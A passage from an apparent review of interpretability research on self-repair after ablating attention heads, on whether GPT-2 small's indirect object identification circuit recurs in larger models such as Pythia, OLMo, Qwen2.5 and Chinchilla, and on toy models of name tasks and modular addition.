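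Gong and colleagues also checked whether any comparable damage would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal affected the task and the overall output. Conditioning on these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. LayerNorm was not responsible either. When they kept the normalisation at its original values, the AUC rose to 0.983, because the rescaling had been making other heads look more important.

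The eight heads ranked highest by the method appear to do more of the repair than the eight on the official list. After the name movers were removed, holding the method's eight at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the official backups. A smaller effect is expected for the official list because it includes 9.0 and 9.7, which the removal didn't change, so holding them in place does nothing. In its response to losing the name movers, a circuit without backups differed from the full model by 0.47. Adding the method's eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit.

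The evidence beyond the eight known backups is weaker. In twelve further cases, the researchers removed a group of heads, such as name movers, S-inhibition heads or induction heads, then ranked the remaining heads both by score and by the damage done when each was prevented from responding. The two rankings agreed more than chance would predict in eleven cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. They then used the method to complete sets of induction heads in eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The heads it chose did better than random ones in all eight models, and better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in five. Some of the twelve cases looked for heads that stand in for name movers, but none of these further tests checked the ranking against a list of known backups. The 0.941 therefore applies to a single circuit in a single model, and that circuit's main heads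 were already known from other methods.

### Self-repair from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether larger models repair as much of the same damage as smaller ones. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each model scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99% of the IOI prompts, so differences in ability cannot explain the results. In each model, they zeroed the heads that attend to the right name and raise its score, starting with those that contribute most.

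They accounted for the effect on the logit difference with an identity:

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

*D*, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the removed heads used to make. *H*, the harm, is how far the logit difference falls. The other three terms add up to the total repair, *D* − *H*. *R* is the suppression that copy-suppression heads no longer apply, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation. Any of these three can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm. The identity shows which components changed and by how much, but it can't confirm or refute a theory of self-repair because it holds by definition, apart from tiny numerical errors.

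Removing the same number of heads does more direct damage in some models than in others, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at 0.5 logits of direct damage each. Pythia-410M repaired about 0.55 logits, so its output favored the right name slightly more than before. Pythia-12B repaired only about 0.12, leaving a loss of about 0.38 at the output.

They repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with a deficit of around 0.8. The table splits *B* into heads and MLPs. The last column gives the share repaired, (*D* − *H*)/*D*.

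| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other heads | MLPs | Normalisation | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
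| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage, and the three larger ones repaired less than half. This looks more like a drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. Among the smaller models, released suppression accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model but almost none in the 1B and 1.4B models, where other heads compensated instead. Because there was only one trained model of each size, some of these differences may be due to chance in training. The error bars cover variation between prompts, not between separately trained models.

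Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the trend to how the models reach an answer. They converted the residual stream after each layer into logits. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. Perhaps small models overshoot and need suppression to correct them, which would leave more suppression to release when part of the model breaks. In the intact models, suppression reduced the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits at 410M and 0.2 at 12B. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training. But when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name, the averaged results showed no overshoot in any model.

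The larger models still have backup heads. In Pythia-12B, the remaining heads together restored only 0.07 logits, but holding the most helpful of them at their original outputs increased the harm by 0.30. The same intervention added 0.15 in Pythia-410M and 0.84 in Pythia-2.8B. The net effect of the remaining heads shrinks as models grow, but the protection from the most helpful ones doesn't shrink steadily. The researchers suggest that some heads in a large model change in helpful directions and others in harmful ones, so most of the changes cancel out. A single head accounted for 90% of the helpful response in the 1B model, compared with 34 heads in the 12B model. The researchers have not yet tested whether cancellation explains the trend.

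Results from a second family of models, OPT, support some of these findings. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, released suppression made up for less of the damage in each larger OPT model, and in the 6.7B model it slightly added to the damage. This comparison covers only one term in the identity, though, and the 6.7B model still showed substantial repair when the researchers removed many heads. In a separate experiment, they measured the effect on the final output of storing the heads' weights at much lower precision, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. In Pythia, it rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not at every step in size.

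The results were less consistent when the researchers removed half of all heads. Average repair decreased with size when they chose sets that included many of the most important heads for the task, but showed no clear trend when they chose heads at random. All the experiments used templated IOI sentences, and those that imitated compression deliberately spared the copy-suppression heads. A developer who compresses a whole model would damage those heads too, and might see less repair.

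### Why the amounts differ, and what GPT-2 small can predict

The two results for models of about 7 billion parameters are hard to compare because the experiments differed in almost every respect except model size. The Chinchilla model made up for roughly 70% of the damage to its middle layers in an experiment that removed whole layers during factual recall and tracked the score of the most likely word. Pythia-6.9B made up for only 32% in an experiment that zeroed selected heads during IOI and tracked the gap between two names' scores, which cancels any compensation that raises both. Either model might have given a different figure in the other experiment.

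Small models do not always repair themselves fully either. OPT-125M is almost the same size as GPT-2 small, and 41% of the damage still reached its output in the low-precision test. Gupta and colleagues did not run their comparison on GPT-2 small, but they examined GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters. Removing its ten most important name-copying heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of this, and released suppression supplied 0.32. GPT-2 XL therefore showed the kinds of compensation that researchers had found in GPT-2 small, but in different proportions.

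As results from GPT-2 small suggested, other models also compensate for removed parts. Researchers have since seen this in several model families, on ordinary text as well as on IOI, and in a model fifty times the size of GPT-2 small. But the size of the effect varies, so the 5% drop is not a reliable estimate for other models. On IOI in Pythia-12B, ablation reveals about two-thirds of an important head's effect, whereas the 5% drop would suggest that it misses nearly all of it. Simple ablation therefore seems less misleading in the larger models, at least on this task. However, anyone who tests compression on a small model could overestimate how much can safely be removed from a large one.

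Self-repair also does less harm to the search for circuits than the example of heads A and B suggests. As Rushing and Nanda point out, a researcher who only wants to know which heads belong in a circuit doesn't need their exact effects. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they will stand out even if ablation understates their effects by half. Ablation is most likely to miss heads whose loss is almost completely repaired, as it is for the name movers, and heads near the threshold for inclusion.

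Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by measuring a head's direct effect separately from the effect of removing it, then holding later heads fixed to see which of them respond. The Pythia experiments show that these checks work in models much larger than GPT-2 small. Predicting the response is much harder. The amount of repair changes from word to word, and in the twelve further cases, conditional co-ablation scores were only weakly related to how much each head repaired. For now, researchers have to measure the compensation in each new model where they ablate a head.

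## The search for the same circuit in larger models

Researchers have looked for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in models up to about 65 times the size of GPT-2 small. They disagree about how much of it recurs, partly because they mean different things by "the same circuit". For example, Pythia-12B compensates much less than GPT-2 small does for damage to its name-copying heads, but the two models might still pick the correct name in the same way.

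### Three grades of sameness

Suppose a larger model also completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its parts match those of GPT-2 small if it has the same types of attention head, such as name movers, which copy names, and duplicate token heads, which detect repeated tokens. Attention patterns and weights can show whether the model has these heads, but it may have them without using them for this task.

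A larger model's circuit has the same connections as GPT-2 small's if its heads also pass the same signals to one another. Detecting the second "John" would then change what the S-inhibition heads write, which would make the name movers attend less to "John". To show this, researchers have to intervene on the links between heads, for instance with path patching.

A larger model uses the same algorithm if it finds the repeated name and outputs the other one, even if its components differ from those in GPT-2 small. For example, it might detect the second "John" and lower the score for "John" directly, without redirecting any name mover head's attention. Correct answers on ordinary sentences can't establish that a model uses this algorithm, because other algorithms would give the same answers.

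### GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the same family. As in GPT-2 small, only a small set of heads directly influenced the logits. But not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour than that of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

In 2023, Merullo and colleagues examined the same model more thoroughly, using 1,000 sentences on which it always preferred the right name. They found every type of component from the original circuit, linked in the same order, from the heads that detect repetition through the inhibition heads to the movers. The one notable difference is in the negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary", the right answer, in GPT-2 small. The only active one in GPT-2 medium, head 19.1, attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. Path patching ranked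 it as the most important head for the logit difference.

GPT-2 medium therefore suppresses "John" in two ways, by directing the mover heads' attention away from the name and by lowering its score at the output. Head 19.1 may be one of the heads that puzzled Wang and colleagues, since it attends to "John" but not to "Mary".

### The same roles, different heads

GPT-2 medium is so closely related to GPT-2 small that some resemblance between their circuits was likely. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied a different family, Pythia, whose developers saved 154 versions of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. The researchers traced circuits for four tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, ranking edges with EAP-IG and looking for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.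 They tested the IOI algorithm only in models with at least 160 million parameters, because the 70M model never learned the task.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed fairly steady.

To see whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and chose three links to test:

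1. from the name movers and copy-suppression heads to the output
2. from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers
3. from the induction and duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads

For each link, they used path patching to calculate

share explained = (total effect of the heads with the expected role) / (total effect of all heads that could act there)

Tigges and colleagues counted every effect as positive, whether it helped or harmed the right answer. The shares should be low in a model that solved the task with other kinds of head. They were generally above 50% in every model tested, and above 70% for the first link. The shares also stayed stable as individual heads changed. Tigges and colleagues call this a stable algorithm, but the test also supports the stronger claim that the connections match.

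Some of the thresholds for assigning heads to roles were low, which weakens this evidence. To count as a name mover, a head had to copy at least 10% of names in a weight test, whereas the name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%. The threshold for copy suppression was also 10%, on a measure that McDougall and colleagues had found to exceed 50% for many heads not considered copy suppressors. However, heads also had to affect the answer to qualify. The researchers tested the S-inhibition heads more strictly, by checking that removing positional information reduced the name movers' attention to "Mary" and increased their attention to "John". The evidence for the second link is therefore stronger than a comparison with the first link's high score might suggest.

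Some parts of the circuit differed between models. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the circuits in GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia models do. In this respect, GPT-2 small resembles some larger models more than it resembles Pythia-160M, which is about the same size.

Tigges and colleagues also found that copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models by lowering the score of the subject's name. They suggested that both names are already strongly predicted when these heads act, and that the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium behaves similarly. However, Gupta and colleagues later found that suppression in Pythia reduced the correct name's lead, so the two groups may have classified different heads as suppressors.

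Circuits in larger models tended to contain more components. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for greater-than, though the IOI figure could easily be due to chance because it comes from at most six models. Tigges and colleagues think that larger models spread each role over more heads instead of giving heads more specialised roles. If so, a complete circuit diagram would become harder to draw as models grow, even if its outline stayed the same.

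The Pythia models share an architecture and were trained on the same text, so similar circuits among them could reflect this common training as much as any general tendency of language models. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that results from one model family can't settle the question.

### Which heads matter most in three 1B models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a preprint from June 2026, Yongzhong Xu compared three model families. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different datasets. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. All three models ranked the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of IOI prompts.

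Xu picked heads by where they attend. Previous-token heads had to attend to the preceding token at least 100 times as strongly as to a typical other token. The name movers were the five heads whose attention at the end of the sentence most favoured the indirect object over the subject, and the S-inhibition heads were five that favoured the subject instead. Xu then replaced each group's outputs with averages and measured how often the model still ranked the right name first.

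If you test several groups of heads, one may seem important by chance. In some layers, removing almost any heads also damages the model. Xu therefore used a matched-random control, which removes the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. Ten random draws give an average and a standard deviation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the control in brackets where Xu reports ten draws.

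| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

By this measure, IOI depends most on previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concluded that the method works across models but researchers must identify the circuit separately in each one.

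The control supports some of these results better than others. Xu divides the damage from removing the chosen heads by the average damage from removing random ones, which gives a ratio of 34 for OLMoE's name movers. The ratio is this high mainly because the random average is close to zero. The result is 3.4 standard deviations of the random draws from their average, compared with 3.9 for Pythia's S-inhibition heads and 2.7 for OLMo's. An earlier control with a single random draw made OLMo's ratio look infinite, because removing those random heads happened to help, but with ten draws the ratio is 4.8. The ten-draw results don't include the previous-token heads, even though these produced the largest effect.

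The differences between models also depend on the measure. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads left its accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads, as Xu defines them, therefore mattered in all three models. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and changed the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47. The later heads can therefore determine the answer even when the previous-token heads are intact.

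Xu suggests that Pythia has already computed the answer before the name movers act, so these heads only attend to it. But Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-1B more than compensated for the loss of its name-copying heads, so self-repair could also explain why these heads seem unnecessary. By Xu's standard, the name movers in GPT-2 small would seem unimportant too.

This also helps reconcile Xu's results with those of Tigges and colleagues, who included Pythia 1B in the range of models they studied. Tigges and colleagues measured which heads act on each link, and used path patching to stop other heads from compensating. Xu measured how the answer changed after removing a group of heads and letting the rest of the model respond. Different groups of heads can matter most in Xu's test even if the connections are the same.

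There are still reasons to doubt that the connections match. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads work through induction heads. If Pythia's worked the same way, removing the induction heads should also have hurt accuracy, but it fell by only one point. The small drop could be due to backup heads or to the averages that Xu inserted. Xu took these averages from the batch of IOI prompts, a choice that had hidden the induction heads' importance in an early version of Wang and colleagues' work. Alternatively, removing the previous-token heads may have disrupted Pythia's processing of the sentence more generally.

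Heads that share a name across models may not do the same thing. Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. Xu describes OLMo's S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's logit, which is closer to what head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. A test based on attention would select both kinds of head, because both attend to the subject. OLMo's heads might therefore contribute to the same algorithm through a different connection.

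Xu ran similar tests on greater-than, on continuing ordered lists and on variable binding, which uses prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". On greater-than, removing five heads cut Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, but removing the corresponding heads in OLMo changed only how strongly it preferred valid years. On variable binding, removing the five heads that seemed most relevant in Pythia raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of these heads mostly attended to the first token of the text and apparently interfered with the task.

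According to Xu, no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared both the same most important type of head and a similar effect from removing it. Variable binding is nearly a counterexample, because removing previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo and OLMoE, lowering accuracy by 32 and 38 points. In OLMoE, these heads also mattered most on greater-than and ordered lists. Xu therefore proposed that mixture-of-experts models of this size rely on previous-token heads for many tasks. This remains a hypothesis, since OLMoE was the only such model in the study and removing these heads improved its performance on IOI.

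### One ablation in Qwen2.5

Circuits might also vary with the design of the attention heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), another single-author preprint, compares two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In Pythia, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several heads share keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, each layer has 28 heads with separate queries but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

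In each model, Venkatesh scored every head by how much ablating it reduced the logit difference, then ablated the heads in order, starting with the most damaging. The last column gives the number of ablations needed to cause 80% of the possible damage.

| Model | Intact logit difference | Layer of the most damaging head | Ablations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 8 of 0–11 | 5 |
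| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 12 of 0–23 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 16 of 0–31 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 23 of 0–23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 0 of 0–27 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0 of 0–27 | 1 |

Qwen2.5 also needed fewer ablations than Pythia on two other tasks. On repeated random sequences, the Qwen2.5 models needed two to six, while the two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28. On factual questions, Qwen2.5 needed one, while Pythia needed between 4 and 135, depending on the model and the set of facts. Venkatesh argues that sharing keys and values concentrates computation in a few places and could make large models easier to interpret. If this is true, it could help with many recent large models, which use similar designs.

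Comparing the models by number of ablations may not be fair, however. Venkatesh explains that ablating one shared set disrupts every head that depends on it. Each ablation therefore disrupts six or seven heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia. One ablation in Qwen2.5 could remove more heads than five in Pythia, even if the computation is spread equally widely in both models. A fairer comparison would remove groups of six or seven heads from Pythia too, or change the output of one Qwen2.5 head without altering the values it shares with others.

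The location of the damage also casts doubt on the claim. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most damaging head is in layer 0, the first layer. A head there could detect a repeated name, as GPT-2 small's duplicate token heads 0.1 and 0.10 do. But removing all the attention heads in layer 0 also cut accuracy on factual questions by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. Completing "The capital of France is" doesn't require detecting a repeated name. It seems more likely that every later layer relies on layer 0's output, so damage there disrupts almost any task.

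Venkatesh's control was a randomly chosen head from a middle layer, and removing it did no harm. This shows that not every ablation breaks the model, but any ablation in layer 0 still might. The matched-random control is a better test of this because it draws from the same layers. When Xu removed five random heads from OLMo's layer 0, accuracy on ordered lists fell by 57.5 points on average, although OLMo doesn't share keys and values the way Qwen2.5 does. A test on ordinary text would also help, because if removing the Qwen2.5 head makes the model worse at predicting most words, the head isn't specific to IOI.

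In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the head whose ablation does the most damage is in the last layer rather than the first, so it can't affect any later attention heads. Venkatesh interprets the difference as a reorganisation above a certain model size. But similar ablation numbers do not imply similar circuits, because a last-layer head can write the answer while a first-layer head can only prepare the input.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differed in their data, tokenizers and training methods, and that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require otherwise identical models trained with and without them. The paper does not include that experiment. The intact models' low scores are another concern. Venkatesh's three Pythia models averaged between 0.29 and 0.55, but Xu measured 4.00 for Pythia 1B. The different prompt datasets may explain the gap, but when a model barely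 prefers "Mary", even slight damage can remove 80% of that preference.

These results show that ablating certain heads harms Qwen2.5's performance. They do not establish what those heads do, so they cannot show that the model's parts, connections or algorithm match those in GPT-2 small.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tried to explain individual heads in a much larger model, though on a different task. The researchers studied DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, with 64 attention heads per layer. The model had to answer exam questions with four choices labelled A to D. The researchers tried to explain only how the model gets from the answer to its letter, not how it finds the answer.

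Small models could not have served as a substitute here, because they lacked the ability whose circuit was being studied. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, and scored 32% when judged on the text of the answers. The 70B model scored 68% on letters. Lieberum and colleagues think the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard.

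They began with each component's direct contribution to the logits. To leave out anything that merely favours letters in general, they subtracted the average over the four options:

net effect = contribution to the right letter − average contribution to A, B, C and D

Out of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. The researchers then saved the outputs of these 45 components on one question and inserted them into a run on another, which recovered most of the performance on the first question. The standard methods therefore worked at this scale, at least for finding the last stage of the computation.

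The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it to the output, much as a name mover copies "Mary". Their queries depend on earlier "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of the right answer. This resembles the connection between S-inhibition heads and name movers, except that content gatherers indicate what to choose instead of what to avoid. Merullo and colleagues found a similar arrangement in GPT-2 medium on the coloured-objects task and borrowed the name "content gatherer".

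Chinchilla therefore matches GPT-2 in general types of component and one kind of connection, but not in the IOI circuit. Lieberum and colleagues did not test every link in their diagram. They also found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

The researchers then asked what information the correct letter heads use. They separated each query and key into its average and its deviation from that average:

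query · key = (*q̄* + *δq*) · (*k̄* + *δk*) = *q̄* · *k̄* + *δq* · *k̄* + *q̄* · *δk* + *δq* · *δk*

Only the last term, the product of the two deviations, carried significant information about the right letter. The researchers could reduce these deviations to three dimensions without harming the heads' performance. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the corner for the right letter.

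To test the natural interpretation that these directions encode "first item", "second item" and so on, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and checked whether the three-dimensional version still worked. Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. But when the labels were random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1 to 4, the full model did badly too, and the heads barely attended to the numbers.

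The directions therefore seem to represent partly an item's place in a list and partly something specific to the familiar letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe what the heads do, but warned that its variable names were correct only to a first approximation. They could not use it to predict how the heads would handle a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. Finding the heads in a 70B model was easier than describing them accurately enough to predict their behaviour on new prompts.

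### Llama, Gemma and other languages

The largest models with published IOI circuits appear to be Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rai and colleagues found circuits in both and showed that many did not transfer between variants of the task. Their tests compared whole sets of edges, so they don't show whether the heads play the same roles as in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues studied models as large as Pythia-12B, where they identified heads that copy or suppress names but did not trace the rest of the circuit.

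Franco and colleagues varied the language as well as the model. They traced circuits in the multilingual model mGPT in four languages and found that the components matched across languages more closely than the connections between them, because the same components often passed different signals. Their traces of Gemma-2 2B gave similar results.

*The Same But Different* (2024) tests whether the same heads matter and play the same roles in English and Chinese. It covers both multilingual models and models trained on a single language. The comparison between single-language models is the harder test, because a multilingual model can use one set of heads for both languages, whereas separately trained models would have to develop matching circuits.

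Even Llama-3.1-8B is small compared with the models that safety researchers most want to understand. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters in total, and 13 times as many active for each token. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters are closer to K3's 104 billion active ones, but researchers studied it on a different task. The direct evidence that GPT-2 small's IOI connections recur comes from path patching in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, about a thousandth of K3's total.

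## Small language models against algorithmic toys

The main connections in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit recur in several larger models, but researchers might have learned the same things from an algorithmic toy with less effort. We can compare the two kinds of model by asking whether researchers know the right mechanism in advance, how much of the model they can explain, whether a new training run produces the same mechanism, and how closely the model resembles a large one.

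### The name task with two attention heads

The closest comparison uses the same task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a simplified version of IOI. Each input consists of a start marker, two different names, one of those names again and an end marker. After "John Mary John", the model must output "Mary". With six names there are 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them. The model has no MLPs or normalisation and represents each token with eight numbers, so it has about 400 parameters.

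With a single attention head, the model gives each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads in the same layer, it is always right. Adhikari calls one head additive and the other contrastive. If each name stands for the vector that raises its score, the additive head writes roughly Mary + John and the contrastive head writes roughly Mary − John. Together they give

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

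The cancellation is only approximate, because the contrastive head's output also points partly in the direction of Mary + John.

It is less clear how the name that the contrastive head subtracts is selected. According to Adhikari, the head attends to the third name and to whichever opening name is not repeated. But a head in a one-layer model can't attend to a name because it is unrepeated. Its query at the end marker is the same for every input, and the key at each name depends only on that name and its position. The ratio of its attention on the first name to that on the second must therefore be the same for "John Mary Mary" as for "John Mary John". Adhikari's attention patterns are averages over many pairs of names, and the averaging could create the apparent preference. When the repeated name tends to draw a lot of attention, its second occurrence leaves less for both opening names, so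 such pairs count for less in the average.

A simpler mechanism would also work. One head could copy both opening names while the other subtracts the third name, since Mary + John − John = Mary. This fits Adhikari's finding that the contrastive head attended mostly to the third name's position when all six names had the same embedding. A model that worked this way would never have to detect a repetition, because the third name is always the wrong answer. The published explanation therefore leaves open whether the model detects repetition at all, even though it has only about 400 parameters and 60 inputs.

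| | Two-head toy | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | one head copies both names | name movers mostly copy the right name |
| Rejecting the subject | lowers its score at the output | S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from it |
| Detecting the repetition | possibly unnecessary | duplicate token and induction heads |
| Use of position | accuracy falls to about 70% without it | the position signal outweighs the name signal |
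| Sequence of steps | two heads working in parallel | several groups of heads in successive layers |
| Backup heads | none reported | several |

The toy model therefore follows the same outline as GPT-2 small, bringing in both names and rejecting one, but it lacks most of the circuit. Its way of rejecting the subject is closer to that of head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium, which lowers the subject's score directly.

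Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, and the second head relied on the first. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for its values and about 27% for its keys. This is a little more like GPT-2 small, where earlier heads influence the name movers through their queries. Two toy models can therefore solve the same 60 problems in different ways just because their heads are arranged differently.

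Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be needlessly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. That is plausible, but the toy model also has fewer layers, a vocabulary of eight tokens and a fixed input format, any of which could make its circuit simpler. To isolate the effect of learning many tasks, one would have to add tasks to the toy model's training and check whether it still learns the two-head solution.

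### Modular addition, the best-explained toy

Nanda and colleagues went much further with modular addition. They trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. The network turns the numbers into angles and adds these using identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

No circuit in GPT-2 small has passed tests as demanding as those for this toy network. The cosine terms that score each candidate answer, at just five frequencies *w*, explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the components of the logits at those five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Removing the ten directions through which the neurons were supposed to affect the answer made the network do worse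 than guessing.

However, researchers later revised part of this account. Nanda and colleagues described the neurons with formulas that include products such as cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work found a better description of the inputs to first-layer neurons, a plain sum of one wave in *a* and one in *b*. The original formulas had passed their ablation test with only a small rise in loss, but this did not guarantee that they were the best description of each neuron.

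### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks trained on the same kind of problem may use a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the method described by Nanda and colleagues the clock, because it adds angles the way a clock hand adds hours. In the alternative, which they call the pizza, the network places *a* and *b* on a circle and finds the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can determine the sum from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

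The two methods give different scores to a candidate answer *c*:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is small when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint does not distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In one network, accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three. When the researchers isolated individual circles in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

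To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with fixed, uniform attention in different proportions. Networks tended to learn pizzas when attention was mostly uniform and clocks when it was mostly ordinary. In wider networks, the switch to clocks required a larger share of ordinary attention. But only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clear circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain in detail. Their threshold for a circle was strict, so these figures may understate how common circles are. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues in support.

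Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that clocks and pizzas are different algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the shape traced by each group's activity over all possible inputs. Both networks produced the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers concluded that the supposed clock network used the pizza's representation, and that true clocks are possible in theory but do not arise naturally.

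*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* also finds a common algorithm, but describes it more abstractly. In the pizza network, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds to one number also responds to numbers about four away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each frequency therefore narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together identify the answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

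These results show that Zhong and colleagues may have overstated the difference between their two main algorithms, but not that every network is alike. The geometric argument applies only to networks whose neurons respond in regular waves, so it doesn't account for the many networks without circles. Even among the networks it covers, one that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus (a ring doughnut shape) instead of a disc. Whether two toy models use the same algorithm depends partly on how abstractly researchers describe it, and the same is true when they compare IOI in different 1B models.

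Researchers can train hundreds of toy models and count how often each solution appears, but OpenAI released only one trained GPT-2 small. To learn how much of its IOI circuit is due to chance, researchers would have to train more copies, and they could not repeat the original run exactly without its training text.

### Planting the answer

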